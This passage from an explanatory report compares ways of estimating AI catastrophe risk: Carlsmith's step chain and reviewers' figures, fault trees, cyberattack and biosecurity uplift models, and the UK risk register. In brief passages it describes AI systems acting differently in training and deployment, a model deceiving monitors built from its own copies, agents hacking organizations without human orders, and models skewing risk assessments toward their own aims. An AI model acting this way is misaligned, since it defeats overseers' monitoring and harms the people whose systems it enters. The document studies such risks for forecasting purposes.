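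### Other people's answers

Open Philanthropy asked a range of people to review the report and give their own probability for each step, and Carlsmith links to their answers in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. Twelve reviewers made their figures public. Their totals ranged from 0.00002%, from the philosopher David Thorstad, to above 77%, from Soares. The median was between 2% and 3.5%, somewhat below Carlsmith's original estimate.

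The table gives a selection, with the last row for a group of superforecasters. The columns follow the order of Carlsmith's steps.

| Source | Feasible | Incentives | Safety much harder | $1 trillion damage | Disempowerment | Catastrophe | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
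| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | None given | 2% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Superforecasters, May 2023 | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1% |

The separate steps are more informative than the totals. Wallace, a philosopher, and the anonymous engineer both ended at 2%, so they would seem to agree in a survey. But Wallace doubted that anyone could build such systems by 2070, and thought serious damage would be almost certain if the systems were built and the earlier problems also arose. The engineer expected the systems to exist but thought early warnings would prevent serious damage. If powerful AI agents arrived in 2030, Wallace would have to raise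 his total a great deal, while the engineer's would hardly change.

Two steps account for most of the difference between Thorstad's estimate and everyone else's. He gave a 0.1% chance that safe systems would be much harder to build than attractive but unsafe ones, and a 0.5% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would lead to permanent disempowerment. Replacing both figures with Carlsmith's 40% would raise Thorstad's total from 0.00002% to about 0.7%.

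Twenty-one superforecasters also reviewed the report through the forecasting company Good Judgment. They first worked alone, then discussed the questions as a team, and others joined in. The table shows the medians from the final round. The forecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps and much more optimistic about the rest. They thought the world would probably build these systems and might well struggle to make them safe, but would contain the damage.

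Their 40% for the last step is oddly low compared with Carlsmith's 95%. Whether permanent human disempowerment would count as an existential catastrophe is largely a question of values, and a record of accurate forecasts doesn't especially qualify someone to answer it. Using 95% for that step would raise the product of their medians from 0.2% to 0.5%.

The superforecasters answered a separate question about loss of control of artificial general intelligence. They gave a 40% chance that such AI would exist by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance that loss of control would lead to extinction or a drastic loss of humanity's potential by 2200. Multiplied together, these imply a chance of at least 2.4% by 2200. This need not conflict with their estimate of 1% by 2070, because the 2.4% covers 130 more years.

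### The objection to long chains

Soares agrees with Carlsmith that the risk is at least 5%, but thinks the method pushes the answer far too low. People want to seem reasonably uncertain, so they avoid figures near 0% or 100%. If they give about 50% to every step, n steps multiply to about 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Three steps give 12.5% and six give 1.6%. Carlsmith's 5% is between these, and Soares suspects that it mostly reflects the number of steps.

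Critics call this the multiple-stage fallacy. Their standard example is from 2015, when the American forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage and about 2% overall. But if Trump survived the first few stages, he was probably a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, so his chances in the later ones should have been well above 50%.

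A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a disaster needs three things to go wrong, and there is a 50% chance that the world is bad at handling AI. Each of the three has a 90% chance of going wrong if the world is bad at handling AI, and a 10% chance if it is good. Each step then has a 50% chance on its own, and multiplying those figures gives 12.5%. But the real probability of disaster is half of 0.9³ plus half of 0.1³, or 36.5%. A careful forecaster would give 50% to the first step, 82% to the second if the first happens, and 89% to the third if the first two happen.

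Carlsmith asks for conditional probabilities, so the method is correct if people follow the instruction. The hard part is imagining the earlier steps vividly enough. Someone who doubts that AI will ever do a trillion dollars of damage has to picture a world where it has, and then ask what must have been true of governments, companies and the technology for that to happen.

Soares and Carlsmith disagree about this transition. Soares thinks that few systems would be able to do a trillion dollars of damage but not to kill everyone, so AI development may pass through that range too quickly for any warning. He also doubts that a warning would achieve much, pointing out that Covid-19 cost trillions of dollars but had not led to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds that example fairly compelling, but he also cites the much smaller nuclear accidents at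 Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, after which several countries cut back on nuclear power. He thinks that an AI attack that killed 50 million people would lead to research bans and even threats of war against countries that continued the research.

Another part of the objection is that a chain covers only one route to disaster, and every added requirement excludes some disasters. Lifland put the six steps together at 30%, and existential catastrophe involving AI by any route at 35% to 40%. Carlsmith accepts that his figure is a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, but doubts that the missing routes make up most of the risk, because nearly every story of an AI takeover includes great damage and disempowerment.

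Some reviewers' answers fit the objection. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44%, but he put the overall risk at 65%. Garfinkel's multiply to 0.4%, but he wrote in a comment on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that he would have predicted "a couple percent". The superforecasters' median total was 1%, about five times the product of their medians for the steps. One of them gave a total of 15% with steps that multiply to 0.4%, and another gave 5% with steps that multiply to 0.007%. They may have been thinking of other routes to disaster, or interpreted the last step differently when they considered it alone.

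These gaps show that the two methods give different answers, but not that the direct answer is better. People often find a detailed story more convincing than its parts. In a 1982 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be suspended. The second group gave the higher probability, although its outcome was a special case of the first group's. Someone who judges an AI takeover as a single story could make the same mistake, and listing the steps helps protect against it.

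### How many steps an argument needs

Carlsmith replies that some claims do depend on several things happening together, and that multiplying the probabilities is not a fallacy in those cases. For example, the chance that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them should be tiny. He thinks the argument about AI needs at least three separate claims: that advanced systems will arrive, that making them safe will be a serious problem, and that people will fail to solve it.

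He also tried a three-step version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This agreement is weaker support than it appears, because he already knew the answer from the longer version and was trying to keep his probabilities consistent. A better test would randomly assign people to the three-step or six-step version. If the two groups' average overall probabilities differed greatly, the number of steps would be influencing the answer.

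The same argument can be divided into steps in different ways. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) follows Carlsmith's argument closely but uses somewhat different claims. One is that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith has no separate step for this, though a system would need this knowledge to behave well during tests and badly afterwards. Adding the step to his list should not change the total probability. A forecaster who gave it 70% should raise the probabilities of the later steps to compensate, and forgetting to do so would cut her estimate by 30%.

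Even steps that nearly everyone accepts can lower the final estimate if people are too cautious to give them 100%. A reader of the reviews pointed out that ten such steps at 99% each would reduce it by about a tenth.

### Steps to disaster and steps to safety

The choice of which outcome gets the list of requirements can matter even more. Soares illustrates this with an argument for survival. Suppose that humanity will be safe only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers take safety seriously and competently. Someone who gives these conditions 50%, 75% and 60% will conclude that the chance of survival is 22.5%, and the chance of disaster 77.5%. (Soares made up the figures for the example, and they are not his own estimates.)

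The same three beliefs, about the time available, the technical problem and the researchers, can also produce a low risk. Suppose instead that any one of the conditions would be enough to save humanity, so disaster requires all three to fail. If they are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.4, or 5%. The forecaster has changed only her assumption about what happens when some conditions hold and others fail.

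Carlsmith objects that the survival argument treats too many conditions as necessary. A mediocre research community might solve an easy problem, and a good one might solve it in under 20 years. But it is no more plausible to assume that one favorable condition always saves humanity. A forecaster can avoid both assumptions by directly estimating the chance of survival when only some of the conditions hold.

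| Conditions that fail | Probability | Assumed chance of disaster | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5% | 0% | 0% |
| One | 45% | 20% | 9% |
| Two | 27.5% | 60% | 16.5% |
| All three | 5% | 100% | 5% |

The total is 30.5%. Most of it comes from mixed cases, for which each of the simpler versions assumes an outcome instead of estimating its probability. A forecaster who disagrees with the 20% or the 60% can dispute that number directly.

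Carlsmith rewrote his argument in positive terms, giving for example a 35% chance that such AI would not be feasible by 2070, and arrived at about a 95% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe. Soares replies that this only restates the original calculation, in which disaster happens only if every step holds and is avoided if any one of them fails. Giving 50% to each of six steps would still produce a 1.6% chance of disaster, and so a 63/64, or 98%, chance of avoiding it.

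### Fault trees

Engineers use fault trees for arguments that combine chains of steps with alternative causes. A fault tree starts with an accident and works backwards through its possible causes. An "and" gate joins events that must all happen, and the engineer multiplies their conditional probabilities. An "or" gate joins causes when any one of them is enough. If their probabilities are small, she can add them to get a close approximation. The exact formula for independent causes is one minus the chance that none of them happens.

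For example, suppose humanity could lose control through a sudden takeover (5%), a gradual transfer of decisions to machines (3%), or a dictator who depends on AI that nobody can replace (2%). Adding these gives 10%, and the exact formula gives 1 − 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.98, or 9.7%. Someone who counted only a sudden takeover would report about half the risk.

Shared causes make both kinds of gate harder to use. Two safety systems that each fail 10% of the time will both fail 1% of the time if their failures are independent. But if both depend on monitoring software that is useless 5% of the time, they will both fail at least 5% of the time. For AI, the shared cause might be a model that has learned to deceive every monitor built from a copy of itself. Unless the tree shows the shared cause as a separate event, multiplying the failure rates will make the safeguards look far stronger than they are.

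In 2017, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum published a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an AI that becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself. Some of the events in the tree depend on features of the AI, and others on decisions by the people who develop and manage it. They combined the tree with influence diagrams, which show how possible interventions would change the probability of those events. They meant the model as a foundation for later quantitative work and did not estimate the overall probability of the catastrophe.

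The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, which published a summary report in 2022, is broader. Its researchers mapped how disputed claims about AI affect one another, including when advanced AI will arrive, how quickly it will improve and how hard it will be to align. In this model, a claim about the speed of progress can affect several later claims at once, which a simple chain of steps can represent only through careful conditional estimates. The report described the structure but left the probabilities to be filled in later. Of these three models, only Carlsmith's included an overall probability.

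A chain of six steps needs six conditional probabilities. If each of six yes-or-no events could depend on all the earlier ones, a complete model would need 63 (1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32), and most of those would apply to situations that nobody has thought about. The larger models represent the problem better, but they require more judgments than experts can make carefully.

### Ord's one in ten

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI that is not aligned with human values at about 1 in 10 over the next hundred years. He presented this estimate, one of the most widely quoted, as an overall judgment and did not break it into steps. He warned that the true figure could easily be three times higher or lower. His estimate allows for the efforts he expected people to make to reduce the danger.

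If the risk is constant over time, Ord's 10% over a century is equivalent to 5.1% over fifty years, almost the same as the 5% that Carlsmith originally got by multiplying the probabilities of his steps for the 49 years to 2070. This agreement doesn't strongly confirm either estimate, because Carlsmith had read Ord's book and used its definition of existential catastrophe, and he tried to take his own general impressions into account when he chose the probabilities.

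Ord's approach avoids the multiple-stage problem, but it is harder to criticize constructively. He notes that experts gave roughly even odds to AI surpassing humans at almost every task within the century. If all of the risk comes from such AI, his 10% implies a 20% chance of catastrophe once it exists. But the book does not divide that 20% into the chance that alignment fails and the chance that people cannot recover from the failure. A reader who thinks governments would respond well to early accidents can therefore only guess how much Ord had already allowed for this, whereas she could change a particular figure in Carlsmith's model.

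Forecasters can estimate the total probability directly as well as step by step, and use each estimate to check the other. When the two differ, as Kokotajlo's 44% and 65% did, the forecaster has to find out whether she left out a route to disaster, failed to adjust a later step's probability to assume the earlier steps had happened, or found the overall story too persuasive.

### From collapse to extinction

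Carlsmith's chain stops at disempowerment, so estimating the probability of extinction requires another step. Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would lead to extinction about 25% of the time. Multiplying Carlsmith's original 5.4% for disempowerment by that figure gives about 1.4% for extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that extinction needs a separate explanation in disasters that begin with the collapse of civilization. Evidence that AI could crash the financial system or start a war supports the early steps of such a scenario, but it does not show that everyone would die.

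Sienicki and Sienicki separate five steps: a dangerous event occurs, it spreads, attempts to stop it fail, a catastrophe follows, and the survivors fail to preserve or rebuild what they need. Survivors can recover without recreating today's technology or institutions, as long as they have the capacity for a viable human future. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probabilities for the transitions between these steps.

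The last step should be estimated separately, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a catastrophe leaves a thousand isolated communities, each with a 90% chance of dying out. If their fates were independent, the chance that all would die out would be 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in a trillion trillion trillion. Extinction is therefore plausible only if something threatens all of them together, such as a lasting change in the climate, an epidemic that reaches every community, or an adversary that searches for survivors. If there is a 2% chance of a threat that would kill them all, the chance of extinction is also about 2%, because the chance that they would all die out independently is negligible.

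The forecasts from the 2022 tournament suggest that superforecasters think about the step this way. Treating their medians for 2100 as one person's answers gives about a 2% chance that a nuclear catastrophe would end in extinction (0.074% ÷ 4%), compared with about 18% for a catastrophe caused by AI (0.38% ÷ 2.13%). The AI experts' medians imply 25% for AI. Both groups therefore seem to think that a catastrophe caused by AI would be much more likely to end in extinction than most people would assume from the history of wars and plagues, perhaps because an AI could keep acting against the survivors.

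A slow failure to recover needs a different calculation, because survivors could recover or die out in any century until one of the two happens. If they have a 30% chance of recovering and a 1% chance of dying out in each century, their chance of eventually dying out is 1 in 31, or about 3%. If the catastrophe has used up easily reached fuel and metals, and the chance of recovery falls to 3% per century, the chance of eventually dying out rises to 25%, even if the initial death toll is the same.

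## Models of particular routes to disaster: cyberattacks and epidemics

Nobody has seen an AI takeover, so almost every probability in Carlsmith's chain is a judgment. Cyberattacks happen every day, so researchers can start from records of how often attackers try, how often they succeed and how much the damage costs. Epidemics that people cause are much rarer, but researchers can at least test in a laboratory whether AI helps beginners with some of the work. In both cases, researchers want to find out how much AI changes an existing risk.

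### From reactors to AI

Nuclear and aerospace engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for accidents too rare to count. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 22 experts, describes a reactor safety study that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. The study was the first large-scale use of fault trees together with event trees, which start from a failure such as a burst pipe and branch at each safety system that may work or fail. To use invented figures, if a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling fails once in every 1,000 bursts, the two happen together about once in a million years. Engineers can estimate this combined rate without data on actual meltdowns because they can test pipes and pumps separately.

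Regulators can then compare the result with a limit. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft.

The method suits AI less well. Jackson and colleagues point out that it assumes engineers can list the ways a system might fail, which is hard for a general-purpose system that people use for almost anything. An attacker would also look for the system's weakest point, which makes an attack different from the failure of a pump in a reactor.

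Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adapt the approach at SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They choose a scenario, made up of an attacker, a target and a type of attack, and estimate four quantities as they would be without AI. The expected yearly loss is the product of the four:

expected loss = actors × attempts per actor × chance of success × damage per success.

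They then estimate how AI would change each quantity. The table shows a toy case in which all the numbers are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 100 |
| Attempts per actor each year | 2 | 4 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 3% |
| Expected successes each year | 2 | 12 |
| Damage per success | $5 million | $5 million |
| Expected yearly loss | $10 million | $60 million |

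Doubling the attempts and tripling the chance of success makes the loss six times as large. If AI also drew in 50 new actors, the loss would be nine times as large, at $90 million.

An attacker must complete several steps, so the chance of success is the product of the chances of completing each one. If three steps have chances of 20%, 25% and 20%, the attack has a 1% chance of success. AI could about triple that by making each step 1.44 times as likely to succeed, so modest help with every step can matter as much as a large improvement in one.

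### Tying the estimates to AI capabilities

To connect these quantities to real AI systems, Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what a system can do. They rank a benchmark's tasks by difficulty and select about five. For each task, they ask experts to estimate a quantity, such as the chance of success, supposing that this is the hardest task the AI can reliably solve. In the toy case, the experts might answer 1% for the easiest task and 3% for the middle one. When a company releases a new model, an analyst can use its benchmark score to find the estimated risk without asking the experts again.

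For each quantity, the experts give a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lies between those limits. A computer then draws a value for each quantity from an expert's plausible range and multiplies the values to get a loss. It repeats this thousands of times (a Monte Carlo simulation), and the spread of the losses shows how uncertain the total is.

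Suppose experts in the toy case are unsure how much AI will help. They think each actor will make either two or six attempts, with equal probability, and that the chance of success is equally likely to be 1% or 5%. The averages are still four attempts and 3%. If the two uncertainties are independent, the expected loss is equally likely to be $10 million, $30 million, $50 million or $150 million, and the mean is $60 million.

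But an AI that greatly increased the number of attempts would probably also make them more successful. If the high values always occur together, the loss is either $10 million or $150 million. The mean rises to $80 million, and the probability of the worst case doubles from 25% to 50%.

Murray and colleagues partly address this problem by taking all the values in each run from the same expert, so a pessimist's high estimate for attempts is combined with the same person's high estimate for success. They do not model the link between the chance of success and the number of actors, although they expect more people to try an attack if it becomes more likely to work.

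### Nine kinds of cyberattack

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios in a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They favored attacks that are already common, dropped unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure, and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to help the attackers. The attackers range from level 1 (amateurs) to level 5 (the most capable governments).

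The researchers estimated the risk without AI from news reports, law enforcement data, security companies and case studies, much of it two or three years old. A cybersecurity expert reviewed each scenario. To test whether such reviews catch errors, the team gave one reviewer twelve probabilities, three of them deliberately falsified. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, although the team tested only one person.

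Estimating the effect of AI took much more work. For ransomware attacks on small companies, each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, or 50 sets of estimates per round. The experts did two rounds, with a discussion led by superforecasters in between. The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

They could not repeat this for the other eight scenarios, so they used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert then checked the model's answers for implausible values.

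The study considers two levels of AI. The lower level is the best AI available in October 2025, when leading systems could solve 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and 12.5% of those in BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities. The higher level is a future AI that can solve every task in both. The table shows the direction of the results for the lower level.

| Scenario | Attacker's level | Estimated yearly loss, compared with no AI |
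|---|---|---|
| Phishing (deceptive messages) | 1 | Higher, with the largest increase |
| Data theft and extortion | 2 | Higher |
| Stealing passwords for sale | 2 | Higher |
| Overloading a company's services | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against small companies | 3 | Higher |
| Ransomware against large companies | 3 | Lower |
| Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility | 4 | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large infrastructure facility | 4 | Higher |
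| Espionage by a government | 5 | Lower |

With the more capable AI, the estimates were significantly higher still. Depending on the scenario, the increase came mainly from attacks being more likely to succeed, from more attackers or from greater damage. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor. The simulated experts reasoned that more attempts would raise the risk of arrest and that attackers lacked the infrastructure to make them.

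The two decreases are surprising, since an attacker who finds AI unhelpful can simply not use it. The simulated experts argued that AI tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical reason. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulation calculates the mean as

mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest)/6.

Suppose the estimate without AI is 20 attackers, with a range from 10 to 120. The mean is 35 because the range extends so far above the estimate. If a simulated expert then estimates 22 attackers with AI, with a range from 15 to 35, the mean is 23. The best guess has risen by a tenth, but the mean has fallen by a third because the range is narrower. The simulated experts often gave ranges that were too narrow, so some of the decreases were probably not caused by AI.

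Human and simulated experts can be compared only on ransomware against small companies. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of other quantities were as much as 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, the gaps compound. If the simulated experts were 70% lower on the number of actors, the number of attempts and the damage, the humans' total would be about 37 times theirs (1/0.3³). The humans' actual estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times as large. If the same gap exists in the other eight scenarios, the simulated experts' figures for them are far below what human experts would have given.

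Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not improve their methods in response, both of which raise the estimates.

Even accurate estimates of expected losses would not give the probability of a disaster. An expected loss of $1 billion a year could come from a thousand attacks that cost $1 million each, or from a 1% chance of one attack that costs $100 billion. Only the $100 billion attack could reach the LEAP panel's damage threshold for a local disaster. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find extreme losses hard to estimate and recommend modeling them separately. They also measure all harm in dollars, so they do not estimate the chance that a cyberattack will kill fifty people.

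### What experts expect about epidemics

Cybersecurity researchers have a widely accepted list of the steps in an attack, but biology has no equivalent. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters therefore directly estimated the overall probability that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again assuming that AI had gained particular abilities and, in some cases, that governments and companies had introduced safeguards.

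| Assumption | Median expert's probability for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The 0.4% should be compared with the 1.25%, because both assume that AI has enabled half of non-experts to make the virus. On these medians, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the increase due to AI (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points). But the safeguards are demanding, because leading AI models would have to stay proprietary and resist attempts to get around their restrictions, and the major economies would have to require companies that make genetic material to screen their customers and orders.

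Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030. By April 2025, tests by the institute and the biosecurity organization SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched them.

The experts' estimate of the risk may not now be 1.5%. An expert who expected this result in the 2030s, and was asked to imagine it happening by early 2026, probably pictured an AI that also had much greater practical skill. If a model passes the test without that skill, she should partly conclude that the test was easier or less relevant than she thought.

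A later survey supports this reading. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports that the institute questioned 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists some months after the o3 result. Their median for 2028 was again 0.3%, even though the definition was slightly broader and included outbreaks with $1 trillion in damage. The two surveys had different respondents, so the comparison is rough, but there is no sign of a fivefold rise.

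Forecasts in the later survey also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less, and a quarter gave 1% or more.

### A laboratory trial with beginners

The later survey accompanied a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial tested whether AI helps beginners with the kind of laboratory work needed to reconstruct a virus. Its 153 participants had eight weeks, all the materials and very little instruction. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Half of the participants could use only the internet, while the others could also use language models from the summer of 2025, including some whose biological safeguards had been removed.

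Active Site published the results in February 2026. In the group with AI, 5.2% completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% in the group without it, and the difference was not statistically significant.

These percentages fit four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the main result depends on nine successes. A rough 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the other group's runs from 0.2 to 2.8. The trial therefore does not rule out that AI more than doubled a beginner's chance of finishing. It is strong evidence against the very large effect that many people had expected. The median forecaster predicted that 27% of the AI group would succeed, or about 21 people instead of four.

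Active Site also pooled the results for individual tasks in an analysis it had not planned in advance. It estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Because the interval includes 1, the result is compatible with AI having no effect.

If the same ratio applied to each of the three main tasks, AI would make people 2.7 times as likely to finish all of them (1.4³). Cubing the ends of the interval gives a range of 0.4 to 18 times. The direct comparison of people who finished is far more informative, because it rules out most of the upper part of that range.

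The virologists made the least accurate predictions. Their median was 30% for the group without AI and 40% for the group with it, while the superforecasters gave 8% and 16%. Parry and colleagues caution that the groups were small. The virologists may have been less accurate because, with experience, they had forgotten how difficult the work is for beginners.

After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

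They also estimated the risk if a repeat of the trial had a different result. The median estimate was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group completed the tasks, 0.7% if 25% did, and 1.3% if half did. These estimates are close to 0.2% plus 0.02 percentage points for every percentage point of success. The forecasters therefore seem to think that most of the present risk does not depend on beginners with AI. It could come from trained scientists, governments or laboratory accidents, since the definition of a human-caused outbreak includes accidental releases.

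The trial is weaker evidence about AI in late 2026 because its participants used models that are now more than a year old. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer ones. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, interviewed 21 experts in late 2025 and reported that language models were performing at expert level in biology.

Better models could help beginners more, but a higher test score does not guarantee this, since o3 had already matched the virologists' score before the trial began. The forecasters expected slow change. They predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% in 2030. On the straight line above, 11% corresponds to a yearly risk of about 0.4%. The people in the earlier study also expected slow change, but AI passed the virology test years before most of them thought it would.

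Repeating the trial with the newest models would still leave important questions open. The trial supplied materials that an attacker would have to obtain, which may make the work look easier than it is. It also gave participants only eight weeks, while a determined group could practice for years. It tested beginners, so it does not show how much AI would help someone with laboratory training.

### Weak links between tests and harm

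Jackson and colleagues say benchmarks are useful for showing whether an AI has an ability, but are poor measures of how likely people are to use it or how much harm would follow. In the cyber study, for example, the largest estimated increase was for phishing, which depends on deceiving people. Neither Cybench nor BountyBench tests deception, so the simulated experts had to guess how persuasive an AI would be from its skill at hacking puzzles.

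Better data would help, but much of it is secret. Companies hide attacks that would damage their reputation, and attackers seldom publicize their failures, so the chance of success at each step is largely unknown. Comparisons with a world without AI will also become harder as AI becomes part of ordinary work, because researchers will have few recent attacks that they can be sure did not involve it. Jackson and colleagues expect estimates of AI's contribution may then have to come from experiments with recruited participants, like Active Site's.

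More detailed models do not necessarily solve these problems. A model with five quantities has ten pairs that might be correlated, and one with ten quantities has 45. Most current models treat their quantities as independent, although an AI that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. Some of the workshop's participants doubted that extra detail was worthwhile with such poor data, because it could make the results look more accurate than they are.

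### Scenarios nobody listed

A model can only include the routes to disaster that its makers think of. In all nine of the cyber scenarios, a human attacker decides to do harm and uses AI as a tool. When AI agents broke into the systems of real organizations in 2026, no human had ordered the attacks, so none of the nine scenarios would have covered them. Murray and colleagues deliberately favored kinds of attack that had happened before, arguing that new kinds would make up little of the risk over the next twelve months. That is reasonable for ordinary losses, but much less so for the largest disasters, which may well have no precedent.

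According to Jackson and colleagues, many current models may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound can show that a danger is serious but not that an AI system is safe.

### Language models in place of experts

Using language models as experts saves months of work, but Jackson and colleagues call it circular because an AI then helps to estimate the danger of AI. A model's answers also reflect its training data. A more capable model might recognize a risk assessment and give answers that favor its own aims.

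The cyber study found more ordinary faults. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower risk for an AI that could solve harder tasks, even though their instructions said that it could solve all the easier ones too. (One of the human experts made a similar mistake, with an estimate three times lower than the figure without AI.)

A single model also plays all five personas, so their answers are not independent. The personas agreed with one another more than the humans did, but perhaps only because they shared the same errors.

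### Testing the models against events

Flood models can be checked against flood records, but severe epidemics are too rare for a similar test. Ten years without a human-caused epidemic on this scale would be only slight evidence that the yearly risk is 0.3% rather than 1.5%.

Researchers can test parts of a model much sooner. Active Site's trial tested one assumption about epidemics, how much AI helps beginners. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues propose publishing predictions before similar experiments take place. One of their models predicts that the number of ransomware attacks per attacker will rise substantially once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, and they expect security companies to notice the rise. If no such rise appears, that would count against the model, although better defenses could also explain its absence.

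Jackson and colleagues recommend building several models with different assumptions and comparing them. Two models' estimates of yearly damage might differ tenfold, yet the same safeguard might prevent the most damage in both. That result could help someone decide what to do first, even though neither model gives a trustworthy probability of disaster.

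## How governments, insurers and AI companies treat the likelihood of disaster

Governments have to choose which emergencies to prepare for, insurers have to set prices, and AI companies have to decide whether to release a system, all before anyone has a trustworthy model of AI disasters. They usually base such decisions on estimates of likelihood, but for AI they mostly avoid giving a number.

### The British risk register

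The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on July 14, scores 95 risks from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. A likelihood score of 1 means a chance below 0.2%, according to the government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Scores of 2, 3 and 4 cover chances up to 1%, 5% and 25%, and a score of 5 covers anything higher. A new pandemic scores 4 for likelihood.

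Going by the guide, AI has no likelihood score of its own. The register scores acute risks, meaning sudden events such as floods or terrorist attacks. The UK government classes AI as a chronic risk, like climate change, and assesses it in the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025. The analysis calls probabilistic methods "less effective" for such long-lasting problems. Its entry on AI discusses job losses, fraud, cyberattacks and bioweapons but gives no likelihood for any of them. In February 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include loss of control. In a written answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the *Chronic Risks Analysis* covered it.

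AI can still affect the scores indirectly, because officials responsible for an acute risk must show how AI makes it worse. If AI makes cyberattacks easier, their score may rise, but the score doesn't show how much of the rise is due to AI.

On this scale, the LEAP experts' 16% chance of a local disaster by 2031 would score 4, as would the Delphi experts' estimates of at least 10% for catastrophic harm from most of the risks they considered. Both are worldwide estimates, and the chance of a disaster that affects Britain is lower. The LEAP medians for a global catastrophe by 2030 would score 1 with slow AI progress and fall on the line between 2 and 3 with rapid progress.

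The register's time limits would also cause trouble, because the government estimates the chance of a malicious event over two years and of any other event over five. An event with a constant 2% chance each year has a 4% chance over two years and a 9.6% chance over five, so it would score 3 if it were malicious and 4 if it were not. If an AI agent hacks a company without orders from anyone, the attack does not clearly belong in either group.

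Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, criticize the confidential assessment behind the register. They report that it leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks with a likelihood below 1 in 100,000 a year. Whether extinction from AI meets the likelihood threshold depends on which estimate the government uses. In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI by 2030 works out to about 1 in 40,000 a year, which is above the threshold, and the superforecasters' to about 1 in 8 million, which is below it.

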